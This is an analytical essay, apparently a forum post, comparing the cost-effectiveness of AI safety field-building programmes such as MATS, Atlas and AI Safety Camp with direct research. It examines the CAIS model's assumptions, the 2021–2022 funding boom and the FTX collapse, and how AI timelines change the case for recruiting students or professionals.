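| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Taken literally, these estimates imply that a dollar spent on the social did about 170 times as much for safety research as a dollar spent on the scientist, and over 6,000 times as much as a dollar spent on Atlas.

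### Where the large differences come from

Cost per person explains much of the difference between the programs. The post's figures imply that Atlas cost about $80,000 per student, an undergraduate stipend about $2,000, and the social about $15 per attendee.

The modellers assumed that spending $15 per attendee would make attendees' later research slightly more relevant to safety, raising it from about 0.21 to 0.26 on the scale above. They did not assume that anyone would change careers. The model had the effect lasting for years, and it counted each professor who attended as ten scientists. The average benefit was roughly half a QARY per attendee, with anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes counted as an attendee.

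A commenter who read the code found this surprising, and also noticed that one step divided by 400 attendees while other settings implied an average of about 312. Another commenter asked where the estimates of changed research topics came from. The modellers replied that they had asked people who knew the events what participants worked on before and after, then weighted the topics by CAIS's own opinion of them. They agreed that this was far from perfect and said they would rather survey participants in future. The commenter answered that the method could help CAIS turn its intuitions into decisions, but was less obviously useful to anyone else.

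The social's place at the top of the table therefore depends on a guess about how much one event changes people's research for years afterwards. The social also can't scale much. A million dollars would pay for about 190 such events, but the same researchers would presumably keep turning up. The modellers expected workshops and prizes to scale much better.

Disagreement about which topics matter can greatly change any of these results. According to the post, two plausible views about relevance could lead to estimates a thousand times apart. A 10% chance of moving a student from a useless topic to one worth 100 is worth as much as a 1% chance of moving him to one worth 1,000, and researchers disagree about the value of topics by at least that much. By contrast, changing wages, fixed costs or students' job prospects by amounts the modellers considered sizeable changed the results for student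 programmes by less than a factor of about three.

### An average recruit against an exceptional scientist

One year of a scientist's work comes out at 84 QARYs, which puzzled several readers. The modellers explained that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on trojans, which CAIS considered ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce to 84. For the PhD student, they multiplied the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for being a student, 5 for the years of funding and about 0.5 for timing. This gives 12.5, or between 8 and 9 with more exact inputs.

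The students in the programmes got no such bonus. Their average ability ranged from about 0.9 to 1.1, apart from the PhD students in the student group, who averaged about 1.5. The published comparison is therefore between ordinary recruits and an exceptional researcher, and q in the multiplier formula is about 0.1.

If the scientist is average, paying her yields about 17 QARYs per $1 million. For the same money, the summer course yields slightly more than direct research, the student group about eight times as much and the stipends about twenty times as much. A funder may be able to identify an exceptional scientist from her record, so it is more reasonable to assume high ability in a scientist than in an undergraduate. But a tenfold advantage is a strong assumption, and most safety researchers cannot be ten times as good as the average machine learning researcher unless the field has recruited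 extraordinarily well.

A later commenter looked for the tenfold advantage in the published code and found that every ability setting was equal to one. The modellers' own explanation implies that they could not have reached 84 without this advantage, so it must enter the calculation somewhere else. The most important assumption in the comparison should be easier for readers to find and change.

The baseline also assumes that the scientist would otherwise have studied something irrelevant to safety. Paying her is therefore also a kind of recruiting, since it brings a very able person into the field for a year. If she would have spent half that year on equally useful safety research anyway, the figure falls from 170 to 85. A donor who supports an established safety researcher may gain even less, because someone else might have funded that researcher.

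### How much less next year's research is worth

The final step in the calculation adjusts for productivity, for people leaving AI and for the timing of their research. It cuts the estimate for the stipends from 18,000 to 340 QARYs per $1 million and the estimate for the summer course from 1,000 to 19, about fiftyfold in each case. The estimate for Atlas, which has the youngest participants, falls about seventyfold. The student group's estimate falls only twentyfold because some of its members are already doing PhDs, and the estimate for the professional events falls about fourteenfold.

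Much of this comes from the research discount rate, the percentage of its value that a year of research loses if it is done a year later. The modellers set it at 20%. In the simple example, that rate reduces 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.9 years done now, so $1 million buys 2.9 QARYs instead of 58. If the students first studied for eight years, the remaining 52 years of their careers would be worth the equivalent of nine months done now. Even a researcher who started today and never retired would contribute the equivalent of less than five years done now.

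The modellers chose such a high rate because new areas of machine learning often grow exponentially at first. An extra researcher matters far more among three people than among 300, and can influence the direction the others take. They thought mechanistic interpretability could plausibly have had 20% or even 30% more researchers by 2023 if it had started a year earlier. They also cited short timelines as a reason for a high rate.

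Like the haste argument, this holds only while growth stays fast, so a growth rate from a subfield's early years shouldn't be extended over six decades. It also describes the founders of a new line of research better than it does people who join an established one late.

Some people would discount in the opposite direction, arguing that the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts that don't exist yet. The modellers replied that current language models already show some forms of deception, and that much of today's work on testing models should still apply to later ones.

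The choice of discount rate makes a large difference over eight years, about the time a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD. Someone using a 20% discount rate would need six years of research at the end of that period to match one year now, while 0.23 years would be enough for someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year. The second person therefore values the same future PhD graduate about 26 times as much as the first.

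The choice of discount rate can also reverse the answer to whether someone should recruit or do research. A 20% discount rate lowers the multiplier of 3.15 in the earlier example to about 0.9, which makes research the better choice. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, the multiplier rises to about 10.

### What a new researcher costs

Evaluators can avoid some of these assumptions by looking at what participants went on to do. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* did this for a programme in which small teams spend a few weeks on a research project. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, which discloses that two of Arb's directors had attended the camp.

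Arb looked up 101 people who had taken part in three online camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related subject. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who plausibly changed direction because of the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who had joined Redwood Research by the time of the assessment. Arb considered him representative of the new researchers.

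A survey gave a wider range. Four of the 24 people who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The four are 17% of those who replied. If the camp was pivotal for none of the others, the figure for all 249 people is 1.6%.

Arb settled on 5–10%, or 5 to 10 new researchers from a camp of 100 people. For camp budgets of $60,000 and $300,000, that gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Arb's summary uses the middle of that range, $12,000 to $30,000.

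These estimates are better founded than expert guesses about a conference social, but they rest on only eight people out of 101, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15% from sampling error alone. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of the eight would have started publishing anyway. The method also gives no credit for helping people who already had research experience, so it can miss real benefits. MATS replied that its own programme mostly tries to speed up and improve people already on their way into the field, so a count of conversions would undervalue it.

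Sam Holton, who wrote the assessment, had expected almost everyone to have been heading for AI safety before the camp, and was surprised to find several clear exceptions. He tentatively concluded that producing new researchers this way was slightly better than funding a typical safety project. Judging by grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, an existing researcher cost about $80,000 a year.

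Whether this is a bargain depends on who pays the recruit afterwards. If a university, government or company pays him, the donor gets a career's worth of research for $30,000. If the donor also has to pay his salary, ten years of his work cost $830,000, or $83,000 a year, which is slightly more than hiring someone who is already available. The recruit is then worth the money only if he is better than the people the donor could otherwise fund, or if there are too few of those people. Arb noted that funders should lean towards established researchers when they are short of money, and towards new ones when they have more money than good projects.

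Holton also tried to convert his result into the CAIS unit. He first assumed that each new researcher would do ten quality-adjusted years of work, which at $30,000 per researcher gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A reply pointed out that at a 20% discount rate nobody can contribute ten discounted years, and that the CAIS model counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half of the recruits would become scientists, which lowered the figure to about 75. He added that a three-year delay would halve that figure.

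The camp yields about 38 QARYs per $1 million, roughly twice as many as paying an average scientist and less than a quarter as many as paying the exceptional one. But the average scientist in that comparison costs $500,000 a year. If a researcher on an $80,000 grant were just as productive, paying her would yield about 105 QARYs per $1 million, more than the camp.

### More recent figures

Good estimates of the cost of a career change are rare. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found that only one of the 17 programmes it audited published a full cost per outcome. Two published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort began.

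MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow a stipend and computing budget totalling $27,000. If a third of the fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field, which is only a guess, this gives a rough minimum of $81,000 per new researcher, before the cost of housing, meals and staff. This figure is not directly comparable with Arb's $30,000, because part of the MATS money pays for research the fellows do during the programme, and the two programmes take people at different stages.

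Some newer programmes try to keep costs down. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* (2025) describes one of them, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a 14-week, part-time programme for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for a fellowship abroad. The report calls the first cohort cost-effective. But the cost per new researcher also depends on how many participants become researchers. If a place costs $2,000, each new researcher costs $20,000 when one participant in ten becomes one, and $200,000 when one in a hundred does.

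These figures also leave out what participants give up. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) examines career moves from both the individual's and the public's point of view. Suppose 100 people each spend 100 hours on a programme and eight become researchers. Together they give five years of full-time work, or more than seven months per new researcher. That is modest compared with a long career, but people give up much more when they leave jobs and spend a year looking for safety work they never find.

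Other estimates convert research into lives saved, which CAIS's modellers avoided because it requires strong assumptions about how much research reduces risk. For example, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year university student, estimates that one additional early-career researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. The result depends on the assumption that each doubling of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5%, a figure that came from a forum comment.

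A member of a forecasting group then pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe was 25%, not the 0.75% the author had attributed to it. The final answer is proportional to this risk, so the correction alone would raise the answer more than thirtyfold. The author, who had used an AI model to find sources, warned that other inputs were probably wrong too and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

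The author discounts recruits' early years, counting a new researcher as 0.3 of an average one for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two, so 3.6 working years yield 1.7 years of average research. The weights are loosely based on a study of Norwegian academics, in which the less productive half produced about 15% of the output. Nobody has checked them for AI safety, but a recruiter who counts every year after a fellowship as a full research year is probably overestimating recruits' output.

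### Which comparisons survive

The CAIS model is most useful for comparing similar programmes. Atlas, the summer course and the stipends were all meant to produce researchers at roughly the same time, so changing the discount rate affects them similarly. The stipends' lead over Atlas is also too large for modest errors in cost or job prospects to reverse. Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the inputs, but the modellers say they compensated by leaning towards optimism about outside programmes. Atlas also had aims other than technical safety research, which the model doesn't count.

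Comparisons between students and professionals are much less reliable because they depend on the discount rate. Even among the four student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

The unit is unsuitable for other comparisons because it assigns no value to work by politicians or lobbyists. A programme that trained an excellent head of operations would score nothing for it, even though research organisations struggle to fill such posts. The model also evaluates each programme separately, so a donor who added the results together could count the same recruit more than once.

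The model is more useful for choosing between field-building and research if it is used in reverse, to calculate how good a researcher has to be. Paying a scientist of average ability yields about 17 QARYs per $1 million, and the yield rises in proportion to her ability. A donor who accepts the other assumptions should therefore prefer her to the student group if she is more than about eight times as good as an average machine learning researcher, and to the stipends if she is more than twenty times as good.

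A scientist deciding how to spend a year can make a similar calculation. Suppose she could either study trojans or run a student group like the one in the model, which produces 50 QARYs. If she is an average researcher, she would produce 8.4 QARYs by studying trojans, so she should run the group only if at least a sixth of that group's output depends on her. If she is ten times as good as the average, she would produce 84, and she should choose research even if the group would not exist without her.

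## What the 2021 to 2022 spending on recruitment achieved

In 2021 and 2022, donors spent far more than before on recruiting people into effective altruism and AI safety. This spending was an unplanned test, the largest so far, of the claim that recruiting others achieves more than doing research yourself, and some of the results are now visible.

Two funders drove the boom. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended over $400 million in grants across all its causes in 2021 (Karnofsky and Berger, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*) and over $650 million in 2022 (Berger, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*). The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It had awarded $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX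 collapsed two months later.

### Where the money went

Most of the recruitment money went to effective altruism in general. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants for growing the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future totalled over $70 million. They included $8.9 million for a coworking space on Harvard Square, $4.7 million for a European summer programme on rationality, $3.1 million for university organisers and $3 million for 80,000 Hours' marketing. A few of the grants had little to do with recruiting, such as $730,000 for a magazine.

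A team of four was responsible for this area. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel regretted not hiring faster or arguing harder for promising opportunities that were difficult to evaluate. She worried about favouring projects with impressive numbers, and hoped to increase the team's grants sharply. A funder willing to back projects that are difficult to evaluate can support good ones that a more cautious funder would miss, but it will find it harder to tell afterwards which of them worked.

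The Future Fund moved even faster. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports that it had made 262 grants and investments by mid-2022, worth about $132 million. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars for grants of their choosing, which it usually approved within 72 hours. One of these grantmakers read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. Few recruits have changed direction so clearly, although Leach moved into biosecurity, not AI safety.

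| Recruitment and related spending | Amount | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, effective altruism community growth, 2022 | Over $70 million | No |
| Future Fund, effective altruism, to mid-2022 | $34 million | No |
| Future Fund, "empowering exceptional people", to mid-2022 | $10 million | No |
| Future Fund, AI research and training, to mid-2022 | $20 million | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, first three rounds of MATS | $5.2 million | Yes |

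The Future Fund's $20 million for AI covered both research and recruitment. It included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and small grants that let university students spend a summer on AI safety.

AI safety and effective altruism were less separate then than they are now. Bergal says that, before 2023, many more of the people now doing useful AI safety work came to it through effective altruism. Some of the general spending therefore recruited AI safety researchers, but some went to recruiting people who chose other causes or did nothing further.

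### Programmes that closed and programmes that lasted

The Atlas Fellowship was among the most expensive programmes. Open Philanthropy described it as a $50,000 scholarship and an 11-day course for talented high-school students. It lists three grants to Atlas, worth $8.8 million in total, the last of them in April 2023. The Future Fund awarded Atlas another $5 million. It is too early to judge Atlas by its students' research, because someone who attended at 17 in 2022 was 21 in 2026. But that delay is a disadvantage, since MATS had hundreds of alumni at work by then.

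Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp, MLAB, took people who were closer to doing research. Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, brought 28 people to Berkeley for three weeks in January 2022, and Redwood planned a second round for about 40 that August. By the spring, several of the first group were working full-time on alignment, but nobody seems to have published a later count. MLAB's teaching material outlasted the bootcamp. *ARENA 2.0*, an impact report on a newer training programme, says its organisers based their curriculum partly on Redwood's. Bergal names ARENA among the programmes she thinks work well now, so some of what MLAB achieved will appear in ARENA's results.

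Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, told Bergal that the resources per attendee at Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, were "kind of absurd". He took this as evidence that the organisers really believed the subject was worth his time, and he left convinced that he should do something about it. Someone less sympathetic might have concluded from the same spending that the organisers were careless with money.

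Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the MATS pilot, in which students did two months of research with a mentor. It then gave $1.0 million for the second round and $460,000 for an extension in London. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, it gave $3.6 million for the third round. MATS kept growing after the collapse.

University groups also survived. They were the most common answer when the 2023 survey asked what had shaped people's careers. The Center for AI Safety's summer course, which the Future Fund had backed with up to $490,000, did not last.

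A programme's survival is only a rough measure of its success. A programme can last because one funder likes it, and a one-off workshop may have done all it was meant to do.

### What happened to some of the people

Bergal's nine career histories connect particular programmes with what their participants did later. She says she "cherry-picked" them to some extent, looking for people who had started AI safety work within the past five years and whose impact an outsider could at least partly see. Anthropic's Claude summarised most of the stories, and the people themselves then named their most important influences. Two of the nine work for Coefficient Giving. The nine include nobody who attended the same workshops and went back to an ordinary job, so the histories can show how a programme changes a career but not how often.

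Marius Hobbhahn is the most impressive case. He joined MATS for its third round and credits it with the existence of Apollo Research. But somebody had given him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he had chosen a master's degree and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022, he got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to do research on the side. He says the money left him with "no excuse", because he no longer had to worry whether the work was financially responsible.

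Hobbhahn would therefore almost certainly have entered the field without the boom. MATS should get little or no credit for him in a count of new recruits, but a great deal in a count of new organisations.

Ryan Kidd, whose path from Australia to running MATS is described earlier, also attended Icecone. Two research organisations had rejected him before he joined the MATS pilot. At Icecone he met Buck Shlegeris and two of Open Philanthropy's leading thinkers on AI, Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra. When he ranked his influences for Bergal, he put his university's effective altruism group first, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second, Icecone third and the research phase of MATS last. He credits Icecone with bringing him over from Australia and giving him the confidence to expand MATS.

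If Kidd joined the organisers of MATS because of Icecone, one workshop's budget may have helped train hundreds of people. But he was already taking part in MATS and might well have become an organiser anyway. Somebody else would presumably have run MATS if he had stayed in Australia, so Icecone's share of the credit depends on how much better Kidd was at running it than that person would have been.

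Open Philanthropy gave $654,500 to Future Forum, a conference that lost its venue at the last minute. Rachel Weinberg volunteered for more and more of the work and learned that a small, disorganised team could still put on an event. She later worked as a web developer and then founded The Curve. She says that founding it depended largely on her personality and on a friend who gave her the confidence to take the risk, but that Future Forum was a major inspiration. If Open Philanthropy had judged the conference by how many researchers it produced, her career would look like a failure, because she had tried studying AI safety and decided that research was not for her.

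Other histories describe smaller effects. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker, estimates that meeting people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. This led to a summer fellowship and then another. Three of the nine came through Harvard's AI safety community, which in Gabriel Wu's first year was seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall. None of the three mentions the coworking space on Harvard Square, though they may have used it. Open Philanthropy spent 35 times as much on that space as on an office for AI safety at Harvard.

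### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Some of the most serious criticism of the boom came from people who had helped create it. Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on threats to humanity's survival, and closed it in March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explained the closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

The office cost about $110,000 a month: $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Lightcone paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to, because it wanted to open quickly and be able to leave at short notice. Around 100 people had more or less permanent access, so the office cost roughly $1,100 per person each month. This is a small addition to a researcher's salary, and the cost was not Habryka and Pace's main reason for closing it.

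Habryka had assumed that the community using the office was roughly on track to solve important problems, so that helping it grow would do good. By early 2023 he no longer trusted that assumption. He thought FTX's dishonesty was larger in scale than the community's other failings but had similar causes. He also feared that people worried about AI had helped speed it up, partly through their role in founding AI companies, and that much of what people called alignment research was hard to distinguish from capabilities research. If he was right, an office that supported everyone would make the bad work grow along with the good.

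Both men also described how money and status had affected people's behaviour. Pace thought that many newcomers had come for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or because they had noticed how freely donors were giving money. One of his interviewees said they often could not tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to work out how the community gave out rewards. Habryka felt that the office had strengthened an inner circle. He had given in to pressure to exclude interesting people who were socially awkward, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

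These complaints suggest a problem with the multiplier formula, which treats the quality of recruits, q, as independent of their number and how much donors spend on them. If free food and easy grants attract people who mainly want those things, q falls as spending rises. Quality may also fall among existing members, since several people told Habryka that their thinking improved after they left Berkeley, though he said he did not know whether their work had improved.

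Habryka and Pace's account is one-sided, as they partly admit. Habryka suspected that some of his unhappiness was the ordinary feeling of watching a familiar community become more professional. Pace interviewed 16 people who used the office and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. His complaint that few new projects came out of the office might also apply to most shared offices.

Some of their doubts predate the collapse of FTX. Habryka wrote a long list of his worries a month earlier, in October 2022. Unease about recruiting had begun by June, when the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA—June 2022* (2022) linked to an essay called "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" among its top items.

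Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly hosts events and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team. When a reader asked why this was better than the offices, a team member replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes people less likely to flatter their hosts. It also chooses more carefully whom to support over the long term. So Lightcone still thought it was valuable to bring people together, but no longer thought it should support a whole community for free.

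### The damage from FTX

The Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, according to Fortune. Redwood never received $6.6 million that the fund had granted it. *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, published by The Deep Dive, reported that some grantees had no funding and others feared they would have to pay back the money they had received. Someone who had left a steady job for a one-year grant could lose their income and their project at the same time.

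Open Philanthropy also paused new funding for work on the long-term future. It then ranked nearly all the grants it had made over the previous 18 months and raised its standard for new ones, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Recruiters had brought people into the field expecting money to be plentiful, and some of these recruits arrived just as it ran short.

The fraud mainly harmed FTX's customers, but it also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, which had accepted Bankman-Fried's money and praise. Nobody knows how many potential researchers it put off. Bergal notes that people now more often discover AI safety directly than through effective altruism. The scandal may have contributed to that change, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and the sudden interest in AI that followed probably mattered more.

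Even counting Bankman-Fried's actions, Bergal thinks the movement has done more good than harm, because without it people would have been less prepared for AI's risks. She presents this as an intuition about many years of work, not a calculation about 2022. She also thinks it makes more sense to judge particular programmes than field-building as a whole. Shlegeris broadly agrees, and says that each year the world is somewhat better off because of field-building done that year or the year before.

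Bergal's employer has acted on that view. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on growing the movement in 2022. But the increase doesn't independently confirm her view, because she works on the team that makes these grants.

### What a lasting researcher cost

Of these programmes, only MATS has enough published data for even a rough estimate of cost per researcher. Its 2024 survey was answered by 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four rounds, which implies about 157 alumni. Open Philanthropy's grants for the first three rounds came to $5.2 million. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* lists another $429,000 for the fourth and mentions a separate grant through a second organisation. If that grant was about $1.5 million, like the equivalent grant for the third round, the four rounds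 cost about $7.2 million, or about $46,000 per person.

A low estimate is about 56 people, the 78% of survey respondents who were working on alignment or control. This assumes that everyone who didn't answer the survey had left the field. A high estimate is about 125, based on MATS's more recent figure that 80% of all its alumni work in AI safety or security. Perhaps 10% to 50% of these people would otherwise have stayed out of the field, but that range is a guess.

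| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of four rounds | $7.2 million | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Alumni still in AI safety | 56 | 90 | 125 |
| Share who would otherwise have stayed out | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| Lasting researchers added | 5.6 | 30 | 62.5 |
| Cost of each | $1.3 million | $240,000 | $115,000 |

The estimate counts every safety job as research and excludes any benefit from speeding people up. It also leaves out other donors' money and the mentors' time.

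At $200,000 a year per researcher, the same $7.2 million would have paid for 36 years of direct research. To match that, each added researcher needs to work for about seven months in the favourable case, a little over a year in the middle case and more than six years in the unfavourable case. This assumes that somebody will pay their salaries, and that the donor could have found other researchers to hire. In 2022, money was easier to find than people. The Future Fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call but still found fewer founders than it had hoped. Much of the $7.2 million might therefore not have bought good research.

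In the middle case, 30 researchers would have done about 90 years of work in their first three years, two and a half times what the money could have bought directly. MATS would then have succeeded even without any famous alumni. In the unfavourable case, they would have done only 17 years of work, 19 fewer than direct spending could have bought, and the result would depend on a few people, perhaps a single founder. Apollo could make up the difference if it has added the work of about six researchers for three years, beyond what its staff would have done elsewhere.

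This estimate makes the boom look better than it was, because we already know that MATS did well. For the spending as a whole, we can use McAleese's counts of technical researchers, which rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. The general spending in the earlier table, together with MATS, comes to about $120 million. If between a third and all of that was for AI safety, and it caused between 10% and 50% of the growth, the boom added between 30 and 150 researchers at $270,000 to $4 million each. Including the non-technical workers whom McAleese counted would more than halve both the low and high costs per person.

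Assuming the same salary as before, each of these researchers would need to work between 16 months and 20 years to match what the money could have bought directly. At the high end of that range, ordinary recruits cannot justify the spending, and the case for it depends on a handful of people like Hobbhahn and Kidd.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from what the donors bought. The $8.9 million for the space on Harvard Square would have covered all four early rounds of MATS, with $1.7 million left over. But MATS could not have used all that money in 2021, when it was a pilot run by students, and a donor at the time could not easily have known that it would grow much larger.

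## Short timelines and the choice between students and experienced professionals

Recruiting takes time now, and its benefits come over the years that recruits work, so it is worth less the closer dangerous AI is. A commenter on *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now*, a forum post written while FTX was still a funder, asked whether people worried about short timelines should be moving others from community building into alignment research. The answer depends partly on whom community builders recruit. If dangerous AI arrives in four years rather than ten, a course for 17-year-olds loses far more of its value than a course for engineers in their forties.

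### Ord on when to do which work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asks which work people should do early and which they should leave until later. The main reason he gives for delaying research on a specific threat is that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI mattered more, that policy was the better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. A person who starts later knows more about the threat and wastes less effort.

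Ord thought movement building should come early because an hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of work later, at least until the movement had reached the people who are easiest to interest. He also favoured checking the movement's course early, since training the wrong specialists does more harm the longer it continues, and improving skills and organisation early, since this brings benefits for longer. Recruits and money can also go to whichever problem turns out to matter, although Carey's experience of recruits whose views had hardened suggests that money is more flexible.

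Ord's last reason for starting early is that some research consists of steps that must be finished in order, just as builders can't put up the second floor of a skyscraper before the first. Extra researchers can't speed up this kind of work much. Ord was least certain of this reason because the business examples he knew had lead times of a couple of years at most.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or on choosing a better direction was worth ten times as much. He therefore expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building to building up flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work. He made an exception for early research that attracts academics and donors or shows whether a risk is real.

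Ord assumed there was plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. With only four years left, most of his argument favours direct research, because researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones and a movement has little time to grow. Checking that the field is working on the right problem still comes first, since two years spent on the wrong one would be half the time left. But if a line of research needs eight successive steps of a year each, it can't be finished in time, however many people join.

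### Two programmes compared

The multiplier formula shows how quickly the answer can change. Suppose a researcher could spend a year recruiting either students or experienced professionals. The student programme is the one from the earlier example: it brings in three people, 30% of whom would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and they are half as good as she is and need three years before doing useful work. The professional programme brings in one person, with the same 30% chance that he would have stayed out. He is her equal and needs six months. With T years left, the multipliers are

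students: 3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (T − 3) = 0.45 × (T − 3)

professionals: 1 × 0.3 × 1 × (T − 0.5) = 0.3 × (T − 0.5)

If T is less than three, the students arrive too late and their multiplier is zero.

| Years left (T) | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 20 | 7.65 | 5.85 |

The programmes are equally good with eight years left. Recruiting students beats doing the research herself only if more than about 5.2 years remain, and recruiting professionals does so only if more than about 3.8 remain. With less than about 3.8 years left, she should do the research. The inputs are invented, but under almost any realistic inputs, a shorter horizon hurts the programme with the longer delay more.

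### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of T vary widely, partly because forecasters define the end point differently. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, listed August 2028 as the date for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a handful of tests such as a maths exam and an old video game. It listed October 2032 for a stricter definition that also requires some skill with physical objects.

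The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a much more demanding definition, an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming one arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. By contrast, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028.

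The formula needs the date when human safety research stops mattering, and none of these forecasts gives quite that. An AI could pass Metaculus's easier tests and still need people to direct its research, or it could take over most safety research years before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants. Used as rough values of T, counted from late 2026, the forecasts range from about two years to 24. Two years rules out the student programme. Metaculus's stricter question gives six years, which slightly favours professionals, and the institute's dates clearly favour students.

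### A small chance of a long horizon

Someone who expects AI in four years may still be unsure. Suppose she puts a 75% chance on four years and a 25% chance on twenty. The student programme's expected multiplier is

0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 7.65 = 2.25

and the professional programme's is also 2.25. The two are equal because her average horizon is eight years, even though she thinks four years is three times as likely as twenty. Even an 8% chance of twenty years, with four years otherwise, would be enough to make recruiting students slightly better than doing research herself.

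One published forecast shows the same effect. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), a guide for student organisers, reproduces the probabilities of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He gave a 50% chance that AI would arrive by the end of 2027 and a 24% chance that it would arrive after 2035. If we treat the 24% as a horizon of 20 years from the start of 2025, the student programme has a multiplier of about 2.2 and the professional programme about 2.1. Roughly four-fifths of the student programme's value comes from the 24%. Kokotajlo's forecast is too old to use for 2026, but it shows that expecting AI in under three years need not rule out student programmes.

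There is a good objection to this calculation, which Ord credits to Cotton-Barratt in a postscript to his essay. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on its risks, so each extra year of research will matter more than if AI comes late, when a larger field will already have done much of the most useful work. Research that produces useful results soon is therefore a hedge against having less time than expected.

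To allow for this, suppose a year of research is worth less if there turn out to be twenty years left than if there are only four. This lowers the value of both the recruiter's own research and her recruits' research, so the multiplier has to be corrected for both.

| Value of a research year if 20 years remain, compared with 4 | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.25 | 2.25 |
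| Half | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| One-fifth | 0.90 | 1.35 |

The professional programme now has the advantage, but recruiting students still beats doing research as long as a year of work under long timelines is worth at least a quarter as much as a year under short ones. Ord's point about nearsightedness is a reason to value the later work more highly, since recruits working in the 2040s would know far more about the systems they were trying to make safe. Governments might also lengthen timelines by slowing AI development, and the extra time would be worth much more if the field had trained people to use it.

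A donor with enough money can fund more than one programme. The guide for organisers recommends keeping a student group running even if timelines are short, because timelines might turn out longer than expected and finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has closed. A few hours spent writing down passwords, roles and past mistakes could do most of what is needed to let the group continue.

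### How long students really take

So far the students have needed three years, and much of the disagreement is about whether they need that long. When a reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked whether short timelines favour direct work, Bergal replied that they count somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as high-school students. For other groups, she had often seen delays of under a year, so she thought most field-building would still look very good "in even very short timelines". Another commenter said that even high-school students sometimes took less than a year.

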